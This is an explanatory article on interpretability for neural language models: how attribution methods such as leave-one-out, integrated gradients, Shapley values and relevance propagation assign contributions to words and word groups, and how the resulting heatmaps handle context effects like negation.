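# Showing how words in context contribute to a language model's output

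## What these displays show and why context matters

A neural language model converts a text into numbers and uses them to produce an output, such as the label "positive" for a film review or the next word of a sentence. Visualisation tools show which words in the text affected the output, and by how much. Many display the text in its original order, with strong colour on the words that mattered to the output and little on the rest, and show the model's output next to it.

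A word's effect on the output usually depends on the words around it. For example, the effect of "good" on the verdict depends on whether "not" comes before it. A display that gives each word its own colour has to assign this joint effect to individual words, and methods differ a good deal in how they do this.

### Tokens, hidden states and two kinds of network

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector). The network then computes further vectors from the embeddings. A hidden state is the network's vector for one position in the text at a given layer or step.

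A recurrent network takes the tokens one after another. At each step it combines the embedding of the current token with the hidden state from the step before, and the result is the new hidden state. Whatever the network keeps of the earlier words has to travel down this chain. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent design, adds gates: values between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the vectors and so set how much of the old state survives and how much of the new word gets in. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the usual way to get a verdict out of an LSTM. The classifier uses only the last hidden state, $h_T$, multiplies it by a row of weights $W_j$ for each class $j$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

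$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j h_T)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k h_T)}$$

A transformer handles all positions in parallel. Each layer computes a new hidden state for every position through self-attention, which combines hidden states from the layer below according to attention weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show the weights for the token "it" at the sixth layer of one such network, where "animal", the noun that "it" refers to, has a large weight. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "it" contains information from other words, so a tool cannot treat it as representing "it" alone. In BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, every position can draw on the words to its left and right, whereas in GPT and similar models that generate text, a position draws only on itself and the words before it.

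### From a score to a coloured review

Every display of this kind explains a single number, the target score. For a classifier, this is the score of one class, such as "negative"; for a model that writes text, it is the score of one candidate for the next token. An attribution method gives each token or word group a contribution, a number representing its effect on the target score. A heatmap shows these contributions as colour strength. Some heatmaps show only the size of each effect, while others use two hues to show its direction, as in the questionnaire for *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), where blue stood for positive sentiment, white for neutral and red for negative. A word that raises the "positive" score usually lowers the "negative" score, so the same review can have opposite colours depending on which score the tool explains.

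*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser-based tool from Google and gives an example using a BERT classifier for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film review sentences with sentiment labels. The classifier correctly labels the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" negative, and the heatmaps mark "not" and "ultimate" as important to that prediction. When a user deletes "not" and runs the model again, the prediction becomes strongly positive. If the user instead keeps "not" and changes "ultimate" to "worst", it becomes mildly positive.

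### Why a fixed score per word fails

Adding up one fixed score per word can't capture how context changes sentiment. Suppose "good" scores +2. "Not good" should score below zero, so "not" needs a score of about −3. But negation words can also intensify a sentiment, and *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) gives the example "not only good but amazing". For "not only good" to score higher than "good", "only" must score more than +3. That would make "only" stronger praise than "good", and a complaint about "the only good scene" would be scored as high praise.

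The three gangster-film predictions show the same thing in an actual network. Suppose "not", "ultimate" and "worst" had fixed scores $n$, $u$ and $w$, and the rest of the sentence scored $b$. The classifier rated "not the worst" above "not the ultimate", so $b + n + w > b + n + u$, and therefore $w > u$. "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" would then score $b + w$, which is higher than the strongly positive $b + u$ of "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". We can safely assume that BERT doesn't rate them that way. No list of fixed scores fits a model that combines words like this, because part of the effect comes from "not" and the word it is paired with acting together. This part, called the interaction, is whatever remains of a group's effect after the separate effects of its members are accounted for.

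Adding a special rule for "not" would not fix the list. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a word's prior polarity, which a dictionary would give, from its contextual polarity, which it has in a particular passage. Many things besides a neighbouring "not" can make the two differ. Negation can work from a distance, as in "no one thinks that it's good". "Trust" expresses no sentiment in the name of an organisation, and "cool" is praise for a car but not for someone's manner. *A Survey on the Role of Negation* (Wiegand, Balahur and Roth, 2010) adds that a complaint that opens with "not only" is still a complaint.

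Networks also don't have to follow English usage. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted the vectors that their networks produced for short phrases and found that "not bad" was closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. A display has to show how the network treats the phrase, even if a linguist might have coloured it differently.

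Even when a method takes the sentence into account, its score for a word could measure either the sentiment the word brings to a phrase or the word's effect within it, and a single patch of colour can show only one of these. Murdoch and colleagues discuss the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a negative passage in a Yelp review. In a simple word-counting classifier, "favorite" is among the most positive words, with a weight in the 93rd percentile, but the earlier methods they tested scored it as neutral or highly negative in this phrase. They count this as an error because "my favorite" is positive and "used to be" makes the phrase negative. However, removing "favorite" may also remove much of the disappointment, so a negative score could be reasonable for a method that measures the effect of removing the word.

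### Context in the measurement, the display and the reader

People may call a display context-sensitive because its measurement accounts for how the other words in a text can change a word's contribution, as "not" changes the contribution of "good". Dunn, Inkpen and Andonie (2021) use the term in *Context-Sensitive Visualization of Deep Learning Natural Language Processing Models* for a method that removes words in groups and compares the classifier's output before and after.

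"In context" may also mean only that a word is displayed within its sentence. A program could colour a whole review from a dictionary of fixed scores, and the result would look contextual even though no score depended on context. Conversely, a bar chart of influential word pairs shows measured effects of context but omits the sentences in which the pairs occurred. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, note that LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution libraries, typically produce bars, lines and word clouds.

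Context also affects how people read these displays. A reader sees "New York" as the name of one city, even though the display colours its two words separately. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the colouring of neighbouring words changes how important people judge a word to be. Good measurement does not prevent this, because the change happens when people read the display, after the tool has calculated the scores.

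### A short history, 2015 to 2021

Researchers were visualizing the inside of language networks before the current methods existed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who plotted the activity of small recurrent networks over time around 1990. In 2015, Li and colleagues studied how a network builds the meaning of a phrase from its words. They trained recurrent sentiment classifiers whose hidden states had just 60 numbers, so they could draw a whole vector as a strip of coloured bars and see how it changed when "not" or "incredibly" was added to a phrase. They also borrowed a method from computer vision that scores each word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in its embedding, and they reported a case where it failed. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the heatmap of their simplest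 network showed no contribution from the first clause, yet the network rated the sentence very negative, which it could hardly have done without that clause. Meanwhile, machine translation researchers were drawing grids of attention weights between source and target words, and LSTMVis and similar tools let users trace hidden states interactively. Belinkov and Glass observed that evaluation lagged behind these visualizations and was often limited to a few hand-picked examples.

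Many new visualisation tools followed the arrival of the transformer in 2017 and BERT in 2018. *Visualizing Transformers for NLP*, a 2020 survey by Braşoveanu and Andonie, examined around 50 papers on transformer visualisation, along with tools that work with any model. It found that matrix charts of attention weights were widespread, but few systems considered the training texts, where many errors may start. It also concluded that no existing system covered all the facets of a transformer. The 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues, which Andonie co-wrote, cites that conclusion as its motive but addresses a much narrower problem. It finds the word combinations that most influence a BERT classifier and shows them in a heatmap. Its abstract claims that the improved heatmaps "increase the understanding of the model". This is partly a claim about people's understanding, so the quality of the heatmaps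 alone cannot establish it.

The research described above used an older kind of model. The classifiers of 2015 to 2021 mostly took a short text and returned one of a few labels; the film reviews that Murdoch and colleagues used ran from 2 to 52 words. Language technology has since moved to large language models that generate text. The August 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, titles its entire first volume "Large Language Models". These models are also transformers (Jurafsky, Martin and Inkpen, 2025, *Introduction to Transformers*), and BERT still appears in research. *Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on attribution for transformers, lists it beside GPT and T5 as foundational. But a generated answer has a new target score at every token, and each new token becomes context for the next, so a method that worked on one label for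 one sentence may not work on generated text.

### What readers want from a display

A developer who debugs a classifier wants to know whether it is right for the right reasons. Tenney and colleagues searched the treebank's development set for the word "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which their BERT model classified correctly. That was too few to show whether the model handled negation robustly, so they also used heatmaps and edited sentences. Other faults are visible only across many examples. When the same tool was loaded with a model that matches pronouns to the people they refer to, it revealed a gender gap in sentences about occupations held mostly by men. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. A heatmap of one sentence could not have revealed this gap, though it might help explain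 a single error.

Auditing a single decision places stricter demands on a display. A lender or regulator may ask which features of an application produced the result, and a plausible display that misrepresents the model is worse than none. The display should be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model computed, whether or not people find it convincing. In their 2022 survey, Braşoveanu and Andonie recommend visualisation for audits but warn that adversarial attacks can easily fool both LIME and SHAP, so an auditor cannot simply trust the output of a popular library.

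Researchers who study a model care less about any single prediction. Li and colleagues compared three recurrent designs on "I hate the movie" and found that the bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, put almost all the weight on "hate", while the simplest network spread it more widely. For comparisons like this, the hidden states matter as much as the output, and a display that covers only the input words leaves out most of the evidence.

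A developer who doubts a heatmap can delete a word and run the model again, but a lay user can usually only look at the colours and guess. Jacovi and colleagues put members of the public in this position by showing them coloured sentences from a supposed fact-checking system and asking how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

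## Measuring the contribution of a single word

To score one word, a tool compares the model's output on the full text with its output on an altered text, or estimates that difference from the network's internal values. Either approach requires choosing which output number to track, what counts as one word, and what to put in the word's place. Software usually makes these choices by default, so people can produce a heatmap without noticing they were made.

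### Choosing the target score

A logit is a model's raw score for one class, before the conversion to a probability. It has no upper or lower limit. In a model with two classes, the probability of "positive" depends only on the gap between the two logits:

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})}}$$

As the logit gap grows, the probability levels off just below 1, and further changes in the gap barely affect it. Suppose that removing a word lowers the gap by 3. If the gap was 1, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.119, a drop of 61 percentage points. If the gap was 8, it falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933, a drop of less than one point. The word changed the gap by the same amount in both texts, but a heatmap of probabilities would colour it strongly in the first and leave it almost white in the second.

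Real classifiers are often this confident. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reports word scores for a film review that begins "among the year's most intriguing explorations". A BERT classifier rated the review positive with a probability of 0.9996. The paper measures contributions in log-odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$, where a change of 1 doubles or halves the odds. "Intriguing" scored 5.03, so replacing it with other plausible words cut the odds of "positive" by a factor of about 33. The probability would still be about 0.987.

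Log-odds keep large effects visible for the same reason that logits do. With two classes, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two logits. Some authors also call the log-odds a logit, and *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out that this differs from the raw scores that deep learning researchers usually call logits.

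A single raw logit can also mislead, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word that raised every logit equally would receive a contribution without affecting the verdict. Subtracting one candidate's logit from another's cancels any shift they share. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this logit difference most when different scores disagree. They write about copying internal values from one run of a network into another, but logits convert to probabilities in the same way when the change is a missing word. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. They also warn that a logit difference can grow because the rival candidate's logit fell, not because the favoured one's rose, and so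 advise checking the two logits separately.

Probabilities are still useful for comparing models whose logits have different scales and for checking where a candidate ranks among all possible tokens, according to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Choosing between probabilities and logit differences can change which words stand out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) plotted one experiment on GPT-2 XL with both scores. The last token of the sentence's subject stood out in the probability map, but the effect there was much weaker in the map of logit differences.

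With a model that predicts the next token, the difference between two candidates also makes the question more specific. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Explanations of the score for "barking" alone usually give most weight to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token does matter, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it fits "crying" and "walking" equally well. When they explained why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" did. For a removed token $x_i$, a target token $t$ and a rival token $f$, their contrastive score is

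$$\big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the text with $x_i$ blanked out.

Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences in which one earlier word determines which later word is grammatical, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores matched these deciding words better overall than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The test is valid only if the models rely on the same deciding words, which is likely for such simple sentences but not certain.

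### Choosing the unit

The scores of separate word pieces can be hard to interpret. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". Deleting only "un" leaves "watchable", which is mild praise, so the measurement compares two different words. Deleting all three pieces together measures the effect of the whole word. Adding up the effects of three separate deletions does not give the same number, because each piece's effect depends on the others.

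Methods based on gradients (the slopes of the target score with respect to the input) compute a number for every dimension of every embedding, so they need a further step to combine these numbers into one score per word. A plain sum keeps the direction of the effect. However, Kim, Yi and colleagues point out in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) that positive and negative dimensions can cancel, which gives a word a score of zero even though it affected the prediction. Summing absolute values prevents this but loses the direction, so the heatmap can no longer show whether a word raised or lowered the score for the class.

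### Choosing the replacement

A tool can remove a word by deleting its token and closing the gap, setting its embedding to zeros, or replacing it with a special token for padding, an unknown word or a masked word. In a transformer, it can also leave the token in place and block the other positions from attending to it. Most of these methods produce inputs unlike those in the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs.

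Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the comma after "clearly" with the padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. A heatmap based on this measurement would mark the comma as evidence of a good review. More likely, the probability fell because the classifier had learned from ordinary sentences and was less confident about an odd one.

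In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the fall in a model's score when a word is removed or replaced is a fact about the model. They object that people expect a contribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If a tool replaces the one word in an input with a mask token, that word's contribution is its score minus the mask's score. The mask never occurred in the classifier's training data, so its score depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. A second classifier trained on the same data from different starting weights could therefore give every word in the dictionary a different contribution.

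A classifier loses more accuracy when a tool removes more of its input. Pham and colleagues deleted one token at a time from the inputs of three BERT classifiers, and accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on pairs of sentences and 1.1 on long reading passages. When they tested the altered texts that LIME uses, which lack about half of their tokens, accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points. Some of this loss reflects missing information, but the results suggest that deleting a single word rarely confuses a classifier badly, and that removing many words at once is more likely to.

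For larger removals, the choice of replacement matters. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five replacements on BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. Mask tokens and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. With zero embeddings, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was up to 10.45 points lower than with mask tokens. They then added a shortened copy of every training text, with 5% to 50% of its tokens left, so that the model learned to handle incomplete input. This improved accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. However, this method requires retraining the model, and the heatmaps then explain the retrained model instead of the original.

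### Sampled words as replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the word with other words that would fit. Their method masks the word and has BERT estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. It then runs the classifier on the sentence with each candidate $\tilde{x}_i$ in place and averages the results, weighted by those likelihoods:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

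The word's contribution is the log-odds of the original prediction minus the log-odds of this average.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the full calculation takes that many classifier runs for each word. Kim and colleagues cut this to 791 on average by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, and the scores barely changed. A sentence of 20 tokens still needs about 15,800 runs, compared with 21 for plain deletion. A stricter cutoff of 0.001 reduced the average to 33 runs per token, and the scores had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full calculation.

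It is unclear whether the extra runs improve the scores. Kim and colleagues found evidence for sampling, which gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the word. But Pham and colleagues compared sampling with plain deletion in four kinds of test and found no evidence that it was better. They also identified a flaw in the design. The original word is one of the candidates, and the prediction does not change for that candidate. BERT gave "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 in the phrase "stepping stone", so the average probability can differ from the original by at most 0.021, however much the classifier relies on the word. When they gave the classifier's final layer random weights, the scores of such predictable words stayed close to zero. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly about half the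 time in film reviews and 65% of the time in the long passages.

Deletion and sampling also measure different things. In a review with the word "disappointing", Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against a negative classification, because stronger words such as "very" could have replaced it. Deleting "bit" does not compare it with "very". For a single word, deletion seems a sensible default because it takes little compute and disrupts the text only slightly, while sampling is better suited to questions about the writer's choice of word.

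### Five ways to compute a contribution

In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is the target score for a text of $n$ tokens, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $c_i$ is that token's contribution.

Leave-one-out follows directly from the choices above. The tool runs the model on the full text, removes one token, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$c_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

The leave-one-out method removes one token, measures how much the model's output score changes, then restores the token and moves on to the next. For a text of $n$ tokens, this takes $n + 1$ runs, including one on the full text. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret if the owner releases the output scores. It typically fails when words are redundant. If a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for a confident verdict,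 so removing one of them changes little and both score near zero. When two words work only in combination, each gets credit for the whole joint effect.

Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing a word without removing it. Li and colleagues got their sensitivity scores by approximating the class score near the given text with a straight-line function of the embeddings, whose slopes are the gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of how much the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero:

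$$c_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

The software runs the model forward once and then backward once to get the gradients for all tokens together, so the number of runs does not grow with the length of the text. It needs access to the model's weights.

The straight-line estimate fails when the score curves or levels off. For example, suppose a function equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives zero, although reducing the input to zero would lower the output by 1. Li and colleagues suspected a related problem in the sentence where their heatmap showed no contribution from "I hate the movie". They thought slopes may be too rough a guide when the network is strongly nonlinear.

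Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces this problem by measuring the slope at many points. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as all-zero embeddings or a row of mask tokens. The software moves in small steps from the baseline to the real text, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

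$$c_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. The contributions of all tokens add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so a user can check whether the number of steps was large enough. The method takes between a handful and several hundred forward and backward passes. The most common problem is the choice of baseline. A different baseline gives different contributions, and the points between the baseline and the input are blends of embeddings that match no real text. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens as their baseline instead of zeros because their tests had shown that zeros disturb the model more.

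Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the words are the players and the target score is the winnings. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, with each word going to its original position, and recording how much the score changes when a given word arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order of arrival. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all words, then

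$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ are added before word $i$. The values add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text.

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the words, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ words, or more than a million for 20. Tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP, one of the methods that *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applied to text-generating models, fits a linear model to the scores of the sampled subsets and uses its weights as the contributions. Like leave-one-out, it needs only the model's outputs. Its typical failure occurs because many subsets lack half the words or more, and classifiers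 lose the most accuracy on such inputs. Sampling too few subsets also adds random error.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the embeddings. At each layer, every unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If unit $j$ has the value $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

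$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

A word's contribution is the sum of the relevance scores across its embedding. Computing it takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, but the software needs the model's weights, the value of every unit and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

The division becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives 3 from one source and −2.9 from another. The total is 0.1, so the formula assigns a relevance of 30 to one source and −29 to the other. Programmers usually limit this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but this loses some relevance. Attention layers and LSTM gates are harder to handle because they multiply two signals, and the formula covers only sums. People have to choose a rule for splitting the relevance between the two signals, and different rules can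 give different heatmaps.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs for $n$ tokens | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output scores | $n + 1$ forward | Redundant words all score near zero |
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Misses effects where the score curves or levels off |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | From about 5 to several hundred, forward and backward | Changes with the baseline |
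| Shapley values | Output scores | $2^n$ forward if exact, often hundreds or thousands if sampled | Relies on texts with many words missing |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and internal values | 1 forward, 1 backward | Changes with the rules, and unstable when inputs cancel |

### A worked example: "not bad"

An invented example shows how two of these methods can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following logits for the positive class:

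| Text | Positive-class logit |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1.0 |
| "bad" (without "not") | −2.0 |
| "not" (without "bad") | −0.5 |
| neither word | 0 |

Leave-one-out compares the logit for the full phrase with the logit after one word is removed. Removing "not" lowers the logit from 1.0 to −2.0, so "not" contributes 3.0. Removing "bad" lowers it from 1.0 to −0.5, so "bad" contributes 1.5. A heatmap would show both words as positive.

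With only two words there are only two orders of arrival, so the Shapley values are easy to work out by hand. When "not" arrives first, it changes the logit from 0 to −0.5, and when it arrives second, it changes it from −2.0 to 1.0. "Bad" changes the logit from 0 to −2.0 when it arrives first and from −0.5 to 1.0 when it arrives second. The averages are

$$c_{\text{not}} = \frac{-0.5 + 3.0}{2} = 1.25 \qquad c_{\text{bad}} = \frac{-2.0 + 1.5}{2} = -0.25$$

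"Bad" now has a slightly negative score because Shapley values treat the interaction between the words differently from leave-one-out. On their own, "not" adds −0.5 and "bad" adds −2.0, so without any interaction the phrase would score −2.5. It scores 1.0, so the interaction adds 3.5. Leave-one-out credits the full 3.5 to each word, because removing either word removes the interaction. This gives "bad" a score of −2.0 + 3.5 = 1.5. Shapley values split the 3.5 equally between the two words, which gives "bad" a score of −2.0 + 1.75 = −0.25.

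The leave-one-out score of 1.5 is how much the phrase's score would fall if "bad" were missing, which is useful to someone editing the text or testing what the prediction depends on. The Shapley value of −0.25 is the fair share of "bad" in the phrase's total score, calculated by averaging its effect over the orders in which the words could be added. The Shapley values add up to 1.0, the difference between the phrase and the empty text, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 4.5. Both measures of "bad" differ from its effect alone, which is −2.0. The dispute over "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" also comes from measuring different quantities.

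The gradient methods can land on either side. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "bad" go from absent to present, and suppose the logit between the four measured points follows the simplest formula that fits them:

$$F(a, b) = -0.5a - 2.0b + 3.5ab$$

At the full phrase, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1, gradient times input gives 3.0 and 1.5, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from the empty text gives 1.25 and −0.25, the same as the Shapley values, because it averages the gradient along the path from the empty text to the full phrase and so gives each word half of the interaction. The matches would be looser in a real network, whose output varies less simply with its inputs. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the result depends on the rule for sharing the product $ab$.

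The choice of target score also matters. If the negative class's logit stays at 0, the four probabilities are 0.731, 0.119, 0.378 and 0.5. These give Shapley values of 0.245 for "not" and −0.014 for "bad". The value for "bad" is now about an eighteenth the size of the value for "not", compared with a fifth in logits, and on most colour scales "bad" would look neutral.

### How current software presents the choices

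*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source Python library that lets users choose among ten attribution methods for transformers, covering both classifiers and models that generate text. Four of the methods alter the input and observe the output: occlusion (the library's version of leave-one-out), LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol, which measures how much the output varies as words are included or left out. The other six, including integrated gradients, use gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation is not among the ten.

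A user loads a model, picks a method, and passes in the text along with the classes or output tokens to explain. In the paper's example, a BERT emotion classifier labels "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as "joy", and LIME attributes that prediction mainly to "thrilled". Typical runs need 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds.

The `inference_mode` setting determines whether the target score is a logit, a probability or a log-probability. The default is logits because each class's probability depends on every class's logit, so one class's probability can fall just because another class's logit rose. The `granularity` setting determines whether contributions are measured for tokens, words or sentences. The default is words because pieces of words are hard to interpret. A third setting multiplies gradients by the input and is on by default,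 so a user who selects the "Saliency" method gets gradient times input instead of the plain gradient unless they turn the setting off.

The paper describes no similar setting for the replacement. Programmers who add their own removal method write the function that masks the input, but users of the built-in methods have to check the documentation or the code to learn what replaces a missing word. Anyone who publishes a heatmap from such a library should therefore report the replacement along with the method, the score and the unit. Poché and colleagues warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things, and recommend applying several methods.

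The paper also outlines a case in which the heatmap looks right but the model is wrong. A developer is debugging an emotion classifier, and KernelSHAP highlights plausible words even where the predictions are incorrect. The cause is that the data sources numbered the classes differently.

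## Measuring the contribution of word groups

Removing one word at a time cannot show what two words do together. Leave-n-out removes a group of n words at once, runs the model on the remaining text and records the change in the target score. For a group $G$, the contribution is

$$c_G = F(x) - F(x_{-G})$$

where $x_{-G}$ is the text without the words in $G$. Each measurement is as simple as in leave-one-out, but a sentence of 20 words contains more than a million possible groups, so a tool has to choose which ones to try.

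### The method of Dunn, Inkpen and Andonie

Dunn and colleagues use a dependency parser to look for promising word groups. The parser links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "The film has a weak ending", "weak" depends on "ending", which depends on "has". The links form a tree whose root, the verb "has", depends on nothing.

The software then removes groups of n tokens from the text. The tokens can be adjacent, like "weak ending", or apart, like "film" and "weak". A BERT classifier processes each shortened text, and the software compares the activation of the target class's output neuron (the unit that holds the class's score) with its activation on the full text. The software selects the shortened texts with the largest differences, treats the words missing from them as the most influential combinations, and colours those words in a heatmap.

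Dunn and colleagues claim that these heatmaps give a better understanding of the model, include more of the information relevant to the classification, and highlight the most important words more accurately. Testing the claim about accuracy requires comparing the heatmaps with the model's behaviour.

### The cost of trying every group

The number of groups grows quickly with the length of the text. The last column of this table shows the number of pairs that a parser links directly, assuming the longer text has ten sentences of 20 words each.

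| Words in text | Pairs | Triples | All groups of one to three | Head-dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,350 | 19 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 1,333,500 | 190 |

Measuring each group takes one run of the model. At 100 runs per second, the short text would take about 14 seconds and the long one 3.7 hours. Removing groups of four from the long text would add almost 65 million runs.

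A parse tree keeps the number of groups small because every word except the root has exactly one head, so a 20-word sentence has 19 head-dependent pairs. A tool can also test triples that the tree connects, such as a head with two of its dependents. A 20-word sentence has between 18 and 171 of these, depending on the shape of the tree, out of 1,140 possible triples.

### What a parser-guided search can miss

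A search that tests only groups joined by the tree misses any combination that crosses a sentence boundary, because the parser analyses one sentence at a time. In the 200-word text, 18,000 of the 19,900 pairs span two sentences. Most of these pairs don't matter, but some matter a great deal. In "Everyone told me this was a masterpiece. It isn't", the verdict depends on "masterpiece" and "isn't", which the tree doesn't connect.

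Within a sentence, the search result depends on the parser's grammatical conventions. For "The acting is not good", some parsers make "good" the root and attach "not" to it. Others make "is" the root and attach both "not" and "good" to it. A search restricted to direct pairs would test "not" with "good" in the first case but not in the second, although the sentence and the classifier are the same. Allowing connected triples would solve this, since "is", "not" and "good" are connected in both cases. Parsers also make mistakes, particularly on reviews with missing punctuation and misspelt words.

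A classifier may also combine words in ways that don't follow grammar. If the training reviews of one studio's sequels were mostly negative, the classifier might react to the studio's name and the word "sequel" wherever they occur together. Someone looking for faults in a model would especially want to find a combination like this, but a grammatical search is likely to miss it. A sensible compromise is to test the tree's groups first, then add pairs of individually high-scoring words from different parts of the text. This would still miss words that score highly only as a group.

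### Joint effects and interactions

A group can have a large effect without its words affecting one another. Suppose "gripping" and "funny" each raise a review's positive logit by 2.0, whether or not the other word is there. Removing both lowers the logit by 4.0, so the pair would rank high in a leave-n-out search, even though its score is just the sum of the two separate scores. Removing words together therefore doesn't establish that they depend on each other, so *Visual Knowledge Discovery with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an overview that Andonie co-wrote, goes too far in describing groups of n tokens as equivalent to context-sensitive text structures.

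The interaction formula separates the two cases. It uses the target score with both words present, with only one of them, and with neither:

$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first only}) - F(\text{second only}) + F(\text{neither})$$

The rest of the text stays in place. For "not bad", the formula gives $1.0 - (-0.5) - (-2.0) + 0 = 3.5$, as in the earlier example.

For "gripping" and "funny", the interaction is zero. Ranking by total effect would put that pair (4.0) above "not bad" (1.0), but ranking by interaction would reverse the order. The interaction also equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the score for removing both words, which for "not bad" is 3.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.5. A tool that has already tested single words and pairs can therefore calculate every pairwise interaction without running the model again.

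The formula extends to three words. The three-way interaction is the interaction between two of the words when the third is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. Computing it takes eight versions of the text instead of four. It could show, for instance, that "only" changes how "not" acts on "good" in "not only good".

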